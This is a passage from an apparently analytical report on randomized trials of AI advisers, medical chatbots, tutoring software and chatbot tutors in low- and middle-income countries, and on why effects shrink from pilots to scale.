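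Poor choice of advice is a plausible explanation for the losses, but the trial did not test it directly. The researchers developed this explanation after seeing the results, and the seven measures they had chosen in advance, including management practices and innovation, showed no consistent pattern. Stronger owners in the control group also mentioned discounts or advertising more often than weaker ones (55% compared with 41%), so these tactics are not in themselves a sign of a failing business, though they may do harm where margins are thin. A more direct test would be to remove discounts from the suggestions for a random half of users and see whether the weaker businesses stopped losing money.

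The adviser's low price is one reason to improve it. In a Columbia Business School article, David Holtz, one of the researchers, estimates that it cost only a few dollars per participant after development. Human training programs mostly cost hundreds of dollars per participant, and the stronger owners' estimated gain from the adviser was at least as large as the 10% to 15% that Otis and colleagues cite for those programs. Holtz suggests that human coaches could help weaker owners use the adviser.

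### Right answers that users did not get

The Kenyan trial can't show how much good advice went unused, because questions such as how to attract more customers have no agreed answer. A British experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used medical questions with known answers. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier, ran it with a different team that included Payne. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache.

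For each scenario, participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each one, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which can search the web. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

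| Test | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 95% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Under 35% |

Participants without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who had one. The groups did not differ significantly in deciding what to do, and people in all of them were right only about 43% of the time.

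Some of the loss occurred because participants gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and participants added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

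Participants were also only slightly better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models' responses included about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers. The health workers in Kano were similarly poor at selecting good advice, despite their training.

Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. Models sometimes scored over 80% on medical exam questions when people using them scored under 20% on scenarios involving the same conditions. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

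The study wasn't set in a low-income country, and its participants were paid volunteers who spoke English, had internet access and were acting out a case, so the results can't be applied directly to a farmer or shopkeeper in Kenya. But they show that people can fail to benefit from a capable model even with a good connection and a familiar language. The experiment took place in 2024, and users may get better questions from newer models. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users to find out whether better models lead to better decisions.

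### Local languages and voice

The Kenyan adviser was instructed to reply in the language of the question, but also to use simple English. None of the trial's three planned comparisons was by language, so the results don't show how much worse the adviser might be in Swahili. Even owners who wrote in English used local words, such as *mitumba* (second-hand clothes) and *bodaboda* (a motorcycle taxi). GPT-4 could handle at least some of these, since its suggestions included starting a *mitumba* business.

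Poorer users may rely more on a local language. In rural Rwanda, the charity GiveDirectly offered a chatbot to people who receive its cash transfers. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) reports that recipients used the chatbot to plan businesses and deal with family conflicts. In *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, the charity says that standard benchmarks miss much of what matters there, including how well a chatbot uses the local language, and asks how good its use of the language needs to be before anyone offers such tools widely. These early pilots examined whether people would use the chatbot and find it usable, not whether their incomes rose.

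To measure how much worse a model's answers are than its answers in English, evaluators can ask it the same real questions in both languages and have bilingual local experts grade the answers. Questions translated from an English benchmark are a poor substitute because they lack the mixed vocabulary and local subjects of real messages.

Spoken questions add another step because software must first turn speech into text. Suppose a model gives good answers to 90% of questions typed in English and 80% of those typed in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. If speech software captures the meaning of 85% of spoken Kinyarwanda questions, and the model answers 80% of those well and none of the rest, only 68% of spoken questions get good answers. A better model might raise the typed Kinyarwanda score to 88%, almost closing the gap with English. But the score for spoken Kinyarwanda would rise only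 to about 75%, still about 15 percentage points below typed English. A claim that the language gap has nearly closed could therefore be false for people who can't type their questions.

### Newer trials with firms and farmers

At a 2026 summit in India, the economist Dean Karlan presented research on AI tools in Togo. He told Devex that in the field as a whole "there's more hype, there's more excitement, than actual evidence" that such tools have an impact (Devex's *AI tools that actually do something*).

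PxD, an organisation that sends farming advice by phone, tested whether coffee farmers would listen to AI advice. It randomly assigned them to weekly calls that were written and voiced by people, written by AI and voiced by a person, or written and voiced by AI. In preliminary results, farmers listened to slightly more of the AI-written calls. Listening is a process measure, so this does not show whether the advice improved their harvests.

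Larger trials are designed to measure outcomes. In *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, Abate (2025) registered a trial of FarmerChat, the service whose photographs Ganesh and colleagues studied. The trial covers 600 villages in Kenya's Nakuru County and will track farmers' knowledge, practices, yields and income over two growing seasons. Another registered trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), has not yet reported results. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot in Kenya that runs until January 2027. In the full trial planned to follow it, one group will get only AI advice, to separate the effect of the advice from that of help with coordination between farmers and local entrepreneurs.

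*The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) is an ongoing study in Tanzania that compares a voice-based AI adviser, voice-based training, both together, and neither. IPA, a research organisation, lists 1,200 business owners in what appears to be the same study. The researchers will measure financial literacy, borrowing and business skills after six months. The study can show whether talking to an AI works better than structured training by phone, which the earlier Kenyan trial could not test because hardly anyone used the guides.

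## Tutoring software and AI tutors in ordinary schools

Mindspark, a tutoring program from the Indian company Educational Initiatives, teaches mathematics and language directly, unlike the software on Peru's laptops. It raised test scores in a small after-school trial in Delhi. After the company and two economists adapted it for government schools in Rajasthan, it also raised scores there, but by less.

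### How Mindspark sets exercises

Each pupil first takes a diagnostic test that gets harder or easier depending on the answers. The test assigns a grade level, and the software starts there, whatever class the pupil is in. It then adjusts the exercises as the pupil progresses. IndiaSpend's *Tech, If Used Correctly, Could Transform Learning in India's Govt Schools* explains that the software also looks for patterns in a pupil's mistakes and chooses material to correct the underlying misunderstanding. For example, a pupil who thinks 0.45 is larger than 0.6 may be reading the decimals as whole numbers, and needs help with place value more than extra sums.

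Many Indian pupils are far behind their textbooks. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, used the diagnostic test in Rajasthan and found that the average eighth-grader did mathematics at about a fourth-grade level. Pupils in that grade ranged from second-grade to eighth-grade level, so a teacher who follows the eighth-grade textbook will be teaching above most pupils' level.

### From Delhi's after-school centres to Rajasthan's schools

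*Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports the first trial, which enrolled 619 pupils, mostly in grades 6 to 9 of Delhi's government schools. A lottery gave 314 of them free places at Mindspark centres. Each visit combined 45 minutes on the software with 45 minutes in a small group led by a teaching assistant. After four and a half months, the lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than the other pupils on independent tests. Both effects are large by Kraft's standard.

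Muralidharan and Singh did not expect these gains to carry over unchanged to a whole school system. The pupils had volunteered, the centres existed only to run Mindspark, and the sessions were in addition to regular lessons. The program was also too expensive for most governments. The economists therefore worked with the company and the state of Rajasthan to redesign everything around the software.

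| | Delhi centres | Rajasthan schools |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 314 volunteers | About 6,500, in whole classes from grades 1 to 8 |
| Time | After school | Six periods a week during school, mostly replacing lessons |
| Staff | Centre staff, who also taught small groups | The class teacher and a lab assistant who did no teaching |
| Computers | One per pupil | Shared by two pupils where necessary |
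| Cost per pupil per year | $180 | $41 in the first year, $25 in the third |
| Mathematics gain after four to five months | 0.37 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Hindi gain after four to five months | 0.23 SD | 0.11 SD |

The Rajasthan trial covered 80 schools. Muralidharan and Singh paired them by size and randomly chose one school in each pair to get a computer lab. The laptops had extra batteries for power cuts. Lab assistants, who earned about $150 a month, kept the machines running and helped pupils log in, partly so that teachers would not resent the program as extra work.

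The gain was slightly less than half the gain in Delhi, at less than a quarter of the cost. After 18 months, it had reached 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi, again on independent tests taken while the program was still running. Pupils in the comparison schools improved by 0.47 SD and 0.31 SD over the same period, so Mindspark increased pupils' progress by about half in mathematics and two-thirds in Hindi.

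In grades 6 to 8, the schools with Mindspark scheduled about 25% more time for mathematics and Hindi, which could explain some of the gains. But the gains were nearly the same in classes that spent the same total time on a subject as the paired school.

### No gain on the school exams

Pupils with Mindspark did no better than those without it on the official exams in grades 5 and 8. The exams cover the curriculum for each grade, but more than 97% of the mathematics exercises that Mindspark gave eighth-graders came from lower grades. A pupil who moves from third-grade to fifth-grade arithmetic has learned a great deal, but may still fail an eighth-grade exam. An evaluator with only the official results would have concluded that the program didn't work.

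The independent tests covered a wide range of levels. Weaker pupils gained more than stronger ones on the easy questions, and in mathematics the stronger pupils gained more on the hard ones, as one would expect from exercises matched to the pupil. This suggests that the matching helped, but the schools also got working computers and an extra adult. De Barros and Ganimian (2021) warn in *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning* that products of this kind combine several components, which makes it hard to tell how much the personalization contributes.

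### When the lab assistants left

In the third year, the program cut costs by sharing each lab assistant among three or four schools. Use of the software fell to about half its previous level. The company saw the drop in the usage logs and worked with the schools to fix the problems. Use recovered within a few months, but over the whole year it was about 15% lower.

Muralidharan and Singh estimate that the program's yearly contribution fell from 0.14 SD to 0.10 SD in mathematics and from 0.12 SD to 0.07 SD in Hindi. These estimates don't come from a lottery, and the declines are small enough that they could be due to chance. But the gain per hour of use did not fall, which suggests that the software was as effective as before and pupils spent less time on it. Observers that year found teachers present in the lab only about half the time, so the assistants had probably done much to keep pupils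 on task.

Managers could see a warning in the logs that they could not have seen in a count of delivered laptops like Peru's. But hours of use are only a process measure and are subject to Goodhart's law. If officials start to judge schools by hours of use, some schools will log pupils in and leave them to play.

By 2024–25, Mindspark was running in 2,217 government schools with about 266,000 pupils. Some recent versions have the equivalent of one assistant for eight schools, which is fewer staff per school than in the trial. Other adaptive software has also done well in Indian government schools. EducationWorld reports that in a trial of a ConveGenius product with 14,000 pupils in 120 schools in Andhra Pradesh, pupils who used it learned more than twice as fast as those who did not.

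### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

A trial that randomizes access to a tool can produce two quite different results. The effect of the offer, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is the average difference between everyone who got the offer and everyone who didn't, including people who never opened the tool. The effect of use is the gain among those who used it because of the offer. If the offer does nothing for people who ignore it, and nobody in the comparison group has the tool, then:

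effect of the offer = share who use the tool × effect on users

Suppose a government offers a tutoring app to 1,000 pupils. Only 200 (20%) use it, and their scores rise by 0.30 SD. The other 800 gain nothing, so the average gain across all 1,000 is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 SD. By Kraft's standard, the effect is large for the pupils who use the app but barely more than small for all those offered it.

A ministry that plans to buy the app for every school should base its decision on the 0.06 figure. The developer needs both figures, because together they show that the lessons work and that the problem is getting pupils to use them.

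Low use also makes a trial much more expensive, because smaller effects take more pupils to detect. By the formula given earlier for the Kenyan business trial, detecting an effect of 0.30 SD takes about 350 pupils and detecting one of 0.06 SD takes about 8,700, before allowing for clustering.

Comparing users with non-users can misstate the effect of use. If the 200 users were keen pupils who would have scored 0.40 SD above the others even without the tool, the comparison would show a difference of 0.70 SD. Researchers instead divide the effect of the offer by the share who used the tool, which here gives 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30 SD.

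In Delhi, not every lottery winner attended regularly. Muralidharan and colleagues estimated that winning the lottery raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi, and that attending for 90 days would raise them by 0.60 SD and 0.39 SD. These figures imply that the average winner attended for about 55 days. The 90-day estimate assumes that each day of attendance adds the same amount.

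### Two trials of chatbot tutors

Mindspark chooses from exercises that its developers wrote, whereas a chatbot tutor writes its own explanations and questions and can discuss almost any topic a pupil brings up. Two African trials have tested chatbot tutors in secondary schools. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank program in Benin City, in Nigeria's Edo State. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a Gemini mode that asks leading questions and mostly avoids giving answers.

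| | Nigeria | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Microsoft Copilot, running on GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro |
| Who was randomized | 1,328 volunteers in nine schools | 48 mathematics classes in 12 schools |
| Length | Six weeks in 2024 | Eight weeks in 2025 |
| Hours | 18 offered after school; 72% average attendance | 12 requested in lesson time; about 15 used |
| Supervision | Teachers with three days' training, plus monitors | Teachers with one day's training, plus a monitor at each school |
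| Who wrote the test | Experts, from the Nigerian curriculum | Oxford MeasurEd, an outside firm |
| When pupils took it | At the end of the program | Within days of the end |
| Effect of the offer | 0.24 SD in English | 0.26 SD in mathematics |

In both Nigeria and Sierra Leone, pupils worked in pairs at a shared device. The teacher gave them a prompt to start with and then walked around the room. In Nigeria, guides provided prompts that told the chatbot to act as a tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers wrote their own prompts and led a class discussion afterwards.

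#### Nigeria

The Nigerian program's headline result was 0.31 SD, but that test included questions about AI and digital skills, which pupils in the program had practised and the others mostly had not. The XO skills test in Peru favoured the laptop group in the same way. The Nigerian program mainly targeted English, where the effect was 0.24 SD. Its pupils also did 0.21 SD better on the English exam that their schools set independently. That exam covered more than the topics taught in the six-week program, so the result is good evidence that pupils hadn't just learned the answers to one test.

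It is less clear that the chatbot caused the gain. The comparison group got no extra sessions, so the trial measured the combined effect of the chatbot and up to 18 hours of additional English supervised by a teacher. De Simone and colleagues argue that extra time with a teacher does little in groups this large, about 30 pupils, and recommend that a future trial include tutoring by teachers without the technology.

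Only 64% of pupils with a place in the program and 50% of the comparison group also took the final test. If the missing pupils in the program group were mostly weak ones, the estimated effect would be too high. The researchers checked this with a method that drops the top scorers from the group with the higher test-taking rate until the rates match, and the effect remained positive. But the results depended heavily on one school. Without Idia College, which had a third of the program's places, the 0.31 SD effect fell to 0.16 SD and was only marginally significant.

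#### Sierra Leone

The trial in Sierra Leone isolated the tutor's effect better because the Gemini sessions replaced ordinary mathematics lessons. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and over 90% of the pupils tested at the start took the final test. Google ran the study of its own product, but an outside firm scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used the tutor.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 SD to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The estimated effect also differed between the two grades in the trial, with a gain of about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and a loss of 0.08 SD in grade 7. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, too few to establish that the tutor harmed younger pupils, but a ministry should not assume that they benefit.

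Google and Fab AI also report that completing the requested 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 SD. This figure is the effect of the offer divided by the share of pupils who reached 12 hours (69%), so it assumes that even pupils who did 11 hours gained nothing. If pupils who fell short of 12 hours also learned something, 0.38 is too high. The study's other estimate, 0.016 SD per hour, implies a gain of about 0.19 SD for 12 hours, half as much.

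#### Years of schooling

Both reports convert their results into years of ordinary schooling, giving 1.5 to 2 years in Nigeria and 1.2 to 1.7 in Sierra Leone. These figures are large partly because the conversion assumes that pupils usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.20 SD in a year. Pupils in Rajasthan's comparison schools gained 0.47 SD in mathematics in 18 months. At that rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would be worth about ten months of schooling, though this comparison is rough because the tests and grades differ.

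### Which pupils gained most

Mindspark helped weak and strong pupils in Rajasthan about equally, but the chatbot tutors helped strong pupils more. In Sierra Leone, the estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) for a pupil who started 1 SD above the average in mathematics, and about 0.06 SD for one who started 1 SD below it. De Simone and colleagues also found larger gains among pupils with better earlier marks and those from better-off homes.

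Toyama's amplification thesis predicts the chatbot results but not Mindspark's. The results may differ because Mindspark gives pupils work at their own level, even when that is four years below their grade, while both chatbot programs built each session around a topic the class was studying. A chatbot can simplify its explanation of algebra, but a pupil who can't yet multiply may need a different lesson.

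Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation, poor digital skills and weak reading held weaker pupils back. Their data don't support the reading explanation, since pupils who read better at the start did not gain more from the tutor.

### Essay feedback in Brazil

Language teachers in Brazil have little time to mark practice essays for the ENEM, the national exam that largely determines who gets into university. Letrus, a Brazilian company, sells a platform that marks these essays using an older kind of AI than the kind behind chatbots. Software measures features of the text, such as spelling and informal language, and a statistical model uses them to predict the grade.

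Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020) randomized 178 public schools in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, with about 19,000 final-year pupils, in *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*. In 55 schools, pupils got an instant grade and comments from Letrus, an AI system, alone. In another 55, they got instant AI feedback and then, about three days later, a grade and personal comments from a human marker paid by the company behind Letrus. The other 68 schools carried on as usual. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, the schools received a total of 8,000 laptops, whether or not they got Letrus, so the trial tested the effect of the software and not of the laptops.

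Teachers ran the program over the 2019 school year and assigned five essays. Between 75% and 80% of pupils submitted each one. The researchers measured the effect with the official ENEM essay and an independently arranged essay of the same type, both in the same year.

Both versions raised essay scores by about 0.09 SD, or 17 points out of 1,000. That is close to the median for education trials, and it closed about 9% of the gap between public and private schools. The human markers made no measurable difference to the scores. This surprised the researchers, because the exam also rewards a coherent argument and a workable policy proposal, and the AI cannot judge the meaning of either. Pupils were still more likely to call their feedback very useful if it included human comments.

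Teachers may have made up for what the AI lacked. With either version, pupils discussed about 35% more essays individually with their teacher. Teachers whose pupils had human markers felt less short of time, but teachers with only the AI did not, which suggests that they did some of the markers' work themselves. This evidence is weak because it comes from a survey that some teachers didn't answer. If this explanation is right, the trial shows that AI with a teacher can do as well as AI with a teacher and a paid marker, but not that the AI would work without the teacher.

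The state then bought the cheaper, AI-only version for all its public high schools. J-PAL's *Artificial intelligence to strengthen high school students' writing skills* reports that an average of 50% of pupils submitted essays in 2022 and 60% in 2023. If the whole effect in the trial came from the roughly 78% of pupils who submitted essays, those pupils gained about 0.12 SD. If pupils who submitted essays after the expansion gained the same amount, the average effect across all pupils would have been about 0.06 SD in 2022 and 0.07 SD in 2023. Nobody has measured the actual effect in those years. The state had also chosen the trial schools from a survey of readiness for online technology, so they were better prepared than most.

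### Whether the gains last

None of these trials tested pupils long after the program ended. Data collection for the Sierra Leone trial finished on 10 December 2025, five days after the last lessons, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials. A test given that soon cannot show how much pupils will still remember after the holidays.

The best evidence on how quickly gains fade comes from Rajasthan. Muralidharan and Singh estimate that 60% to 70% of a gain in test scores persists from one year to the next. If 65% persists, the 0.22 SD gain in mathematics would shrink to 0.14 SD a year after the program stopped and to 0.09 SD after two years. The researchers had planned to follow the pupils longer, but soon after the program's third year, India's schools closed for about 18 months during the Covid pandemic.

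Fading also limits what a longer program can achieve. De Simone and colleagues predict that a full school year of the Nigerian program would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD, assuming every session adds the same amount. In Rajasthan, the gain in mathematics was 0.22 SD after 18 months and only 0.24 SD after 30, because much of the third year's learning replaced what pupils had lost. An effect of 2 SD from one year of tutoring would be extraordinary, and a six-week trial is very weak evidence for it.

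### How much supervision the tools need

The monitors in Sierra Leone charged the tablets before lessons and came in when something broke. Their presence may also have reminded teachers to hold the sessions. Google and Fab AI were surprised by how much classes used the tutor, since voluntary take-up of new educational tools is often around 5%. If a tool that raises its users' scores by 0.30 SD reached only 5% of pupils, the average gain would be 0.015 SD. Take-up should be much higher in classes where a teacher runs the session, but nobody knows how many sessions would take place without a monitor at the school.

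An experiment could settle this by giving every school the tutor but only a random half of them a monitor. Mindspark's funders once planned something similar. The Global Innovation Fund's *EI Investment Assessment Executive Summary* describes a "light touch" version in which teachers would run the labs and one coordinator would look after several schools. The fund and the company dropped the plan because they expected a light-touch rollout in more than 2,600 schools in Andhra Pradesh, but that rollout never happened.

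Results from two more trials are still to come. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) is a registered trial of the same Google tutor for science lessons in Indian schools. Letrus has planned a trial in the state of Ceará that would follow pupils into university and work, where a lasting improvement in writing ought to matter most.

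## How much results shrink between pilot and scale

Mindspark's gain in mathematics was less than half as large in Rajasthan's schools as in Delhi's after-school centres. One program, or even seven well-known deployments, are too few to establish whether such a drop is typical, but economists have looked for more general evidence in larger sets of trials. Those trials tested interventions such as extra teachers, cash payments, bed nets and letters about energy use, rather than AI. The results are still relevant to AI because much of the shrinkage came from the choice of sites, staff and users, and AI products depend on those too.

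### The same teachers under a charity and under the government

In 2009 Kenya's government announced that it would pay for extra primary school teachers on short contracts. An earlier charity-run program of this kind in western Kenya had raised test scores by about 0.3 SD. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether the government could achieve similar gains. They randomly divided 192 crowded government schools into three groups of 64. Each school in the first group got a contract teacher through the education ministry, each school in the second got one through the charity World Vision, and the third group got none. The ministry and World Vision used the same contract terms. Teachers earned $67 or $121 a month, compared with an average of $261 for civil servants, and a school could replace a teacher who did badly.

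After 17 months, pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.18 SD higher than those in the comparison schools. Pupils in the government's schools scored 0.02 SD higher, which is effectively zero.

The contrast between those two numbers is less secure than it looks, because it depends on adjusting for earlier test scores. The government's schools started further ahead of the comparison schools than the charity's did (0.14 SD against 0.04 SD). Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 SD for the charity and 0.12 SD for the government, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjusting is right if the uneven start was also due to chance, and the researchers checked the lottery and the test data and found no fault in either.

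The ministry was about as good as the charity at hiring. The ministry's schools had a teacher for 11.6 of the 17 months, compared with 13.0 for the charity's. But the ministry's teachers waited longer for their pay and received fewer monitoring visits, and pupils learned less where pay was late.

Bold and colleagues also suspect a political cause, though they call the evidence tentative. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. Like Peru with its laptops, it did not wait for the results. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for the recruits, who got them by September 2011. A teacher who expects a permanent job has little reason to worry about losing a temporary one. A charity that hires a few dozen teachers is unlikely to provoke a national union, so a pilot would not have revealed the problem.

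The best version of the program combined higher pay with training for the parents' committees that oversaw the teacher, and it raised scores by 0.4 SD. This estimate is rough because only 16 schools were assigned to that version. The national program did not adopt the combination.

### How well one evaluation predicts the next

Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, used 635 evaluations of 20 types of development program to estimate how well a result in one place predicts the result elsewhere. For each pair of program and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, Vivalt measured how much the results varied between studies.

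One study's result alone correctly predicted whether the next effect would be positive or negative 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The typical error was 2.15 times the size of the average effect, so if a kind of program raised scores by 0.10 SD on average, a prediction for a new place would typically miss by about 0.2 SD. The published figures seem slightly worse. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, gives them as 61% for the direction of the effect and 249% for the typical error.

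Many of these programs have effects close to zero, where a small change can flip the sign, so a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was harmed. The direction of the effect was much more predictable for bed nets and malaria, conditional cash transfers and enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance, where predictions were right at least 90% of the time. Reminders may work across settings because little is required of recipients, who already know what to do, whereas advice from a language model depends on many more steps.

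Random noise from small samples accounted for only about 9% of the variation in results. The programs really had different effects in different places, so larger trials would not have made the results agree.

Effects were also about 0.08 SD smaller when a government ran the program, which is most of the 0.10 SD effect of a typical education trial. Vivalt (2020) reports that government programs had smaller effects even after controlling for sample size. Governments may work in harder places or run different versions of a program, so this comparison alone can't show that government management caused the difference. The Kenyan trial is better evidence because a lottery decided who ran the program.

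### Early sites and published trials

The company Opower mails households a report that compares their energy use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collects the results of 111 randomized trials of these reports in the United States, covering 8.6 million households. Households cut their electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by about 1.3% at the 101 later sites.

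Allcott used ten trials with over 500,000 households, which would normally count as very strong evidence, to predict the later results, adjusting for factors such as home size and electric heating. The predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, no better than assuming that later sites would match the early ones. The adjustments could not capture why some places had joined first. Electricity companies in richer, more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Many companies also started with the heaviest users, who had the most to save.

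*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares published studies of nudges with 126 trials run by two US "nudge units", teams that test nudges for federal agencies and cities. Nudges are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. The nudge units' trials involved 23 million people. On average, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in 26 published papers and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

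| Study | Smaller, earlier or published | Larger, later or government-run | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and colleagues | 0.18 SD | 0.02 SD | About 90% |
| Allcott | 1.7% of electricity | 1.3% of electricity | About 25% |
| DellaVigna and Linos | 8.7 points | 1.4 points | About 85% |

No standard discount fits all three cases. Halving every pilot result would have underestimated the effect of the energy reports at scale and greatly overestimated the effects of the teachers and the nudges.

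DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70% of the gap for nudges comes from selective publication, rather than from nudges losing effect at scale. Researchers write up, and journals accept, mainly the trials with significant results. In their 2020 draft, they had thought this could account for the whole gap. Most of the remainder comes from differences in the nudges. The published trials more often involved in-person contact, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

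Small trials make selective publication much more misleading. The median group in the published trials had 484 people, so a typical trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. A result from a trial that size has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant by the usual conventions. If the true effect is 1.4 points, about one trial in eleven will reach that threshold by chance, and each of those will overstate the effect at least threefold. If only those trials are published, readers will see a large and apparently well-supported effect. The median group in the government trials had about 10,000 people, so a result of 0.6 points was enough to be statistically significant.

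Experience seems to help people predict the real size of an effect. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the nudge units' average before seeing it. The median forecast was 4 points, but among people who worked on nudges it was just under 2. People may also be slow to change their minds after disappointing results. In a 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize*, Vivalt described research in which policymakers readily accepted evidence that was better than they had expected but only partly accepted evidence that was worse.

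### Five causes, and the data that would reveal them

One reason results shrink is that organisers tend to begin where a program is likely to work. Allcott gives the example of two large American trials in the 1990s that tested surgery on the carotid artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After they succeeded, use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. To detect this kind of selection, evaluators need a list of every site the organisers approached, including those that refused, with enough basic facts to check whether the pilot sites were richer, better staffed or keener than the rest. Choosing the pilot sites by lottery would largely prevent the problem.

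Pilots also get better staff and more support. A program like Kenya's may end up with less able teachers as it grows to 18,000 of them, whereas software can run exactly the same model in the 200th clinic as in the first. But the people who support the software are harder to replicate, and Rajasthan's schools used Mindspark less when they had to share lab assistants. Evaluators could measure how much help pilot sites received by recording support hours, site visits and days spent waiting for repairs. They could then test how much that help mattered by varying it at random.

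Detecting selective publication requires a public register where researchers must enter their trials before they have results, so that anyone can count how many registered trials never published results. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a study of large, publicly funded heart disease trials. Before registration became compulsory, 57% of the trials reported a benefit, and afterwards 8% did. Other changes over the same years may have contributed, such as the easy improvements having already been found, but a drop that large is hard to explain without selective reporting.

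The users may differ as well. Pilots often recruit volunteers, while a rollout also reaches people who wouldn't have volunteered. In the Kenyan business trial, the AI adviser changed performance by about +0.19 SD among stronger owners and −0.09 SD among weaker ones. If those estimates are right, the average gain would be 0.16 SD in a pilot where 90% of the owners were strong, but almost zero in a rollout where 30% were, even if the adviser and how people used it stayed the same. Evaluators can anticipate this if they record who declined or dropped out and report results separately for different kinds of user.

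Some effects appear only when nearly everyone takes part. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, warns in a technical note that extending an innovation to a whole country may change how people implement it. It may also change prices. Suppose an advice app raises a farmer's maize harvest by 10%. In a small pilot, the price of maize stays the same, so the farmer's income from maize also rises by 10%. If most farmers in the region use the app and the price falls by 8%, a user's maize income rises by only about 1%, and the maize income of a farmer without the app falls by 8%.

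An ordinary trial in that region could miss this because users and non-users sell at the same low price, so comparing them would still show a 10% advantage for users. To measure the real effect, researchers would have to randomly choose whole market areas where the app would be widely used, keep it out of others, and track the income of non-users too. The areas would also need to be far enough apart that maize from one did not lower prices in the next.

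### Pilotitis

Many tools never reach the scale at which their results could shrink. People who work in mobile health use "pilotitis" to describe how donors and charities start one small trial after another, hardly any of which become part of the national health service. A donor can pay for a one-year pilot and announce it, but a ministry that takes over the tool has to fund phones, training and repairs every year afterwards. Uganda's 2012 moratorium on digital health projects was a reaction to pilotitis.

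Innovations for Poverty Action's *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach* describes a graveyard "littered with pilot projects that showed initial promise but never scaled". These projects are weak evidence about what happens at scale, because some would have failed there but others may have lost their funding. Growth also doesn't guarantee that a tool works well. Mobile money is far beyond the pilot stage, yet when the organisation measured services in three countries, it found that as many as 39% of transactions failed.

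An AI pilot in Uganda now faces the same transition from pilot to scale. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a system that monitors illnesses with fever in four districts. The main reported result is that the system closely matched the judgements of Village Health Teams, the community workers who are often a family's first contact with the health service.

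The workers' judgement is therefore the reference standard, and it may be wrong. Suppose they correctly decide whether a fever needs urgent attention in 70% of cases, and the AI agrees with them in 90%. The AI could be right in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on which is right when they disagree. Agreement also doesn't measure whether health officials learn of outbreaks sooner, which is the main purpose of surveillance. The system could be valuable even if its judgement were no better than the workers', provided it got their reports to the district office days earlier and somebody there acted on them.

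### Systems with no published evaluation

Most public AI systems in poorer countries have no pilot and field results to compare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's review cites an inventory of 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America and the Caribbean, used in areas such as welfare, health and policing. For most of them, the researchers who compiled the inventory could not find out who operates the system, whether it is still running or whether anyone has evaluated it. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, the review found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments by outsiders in ten years.

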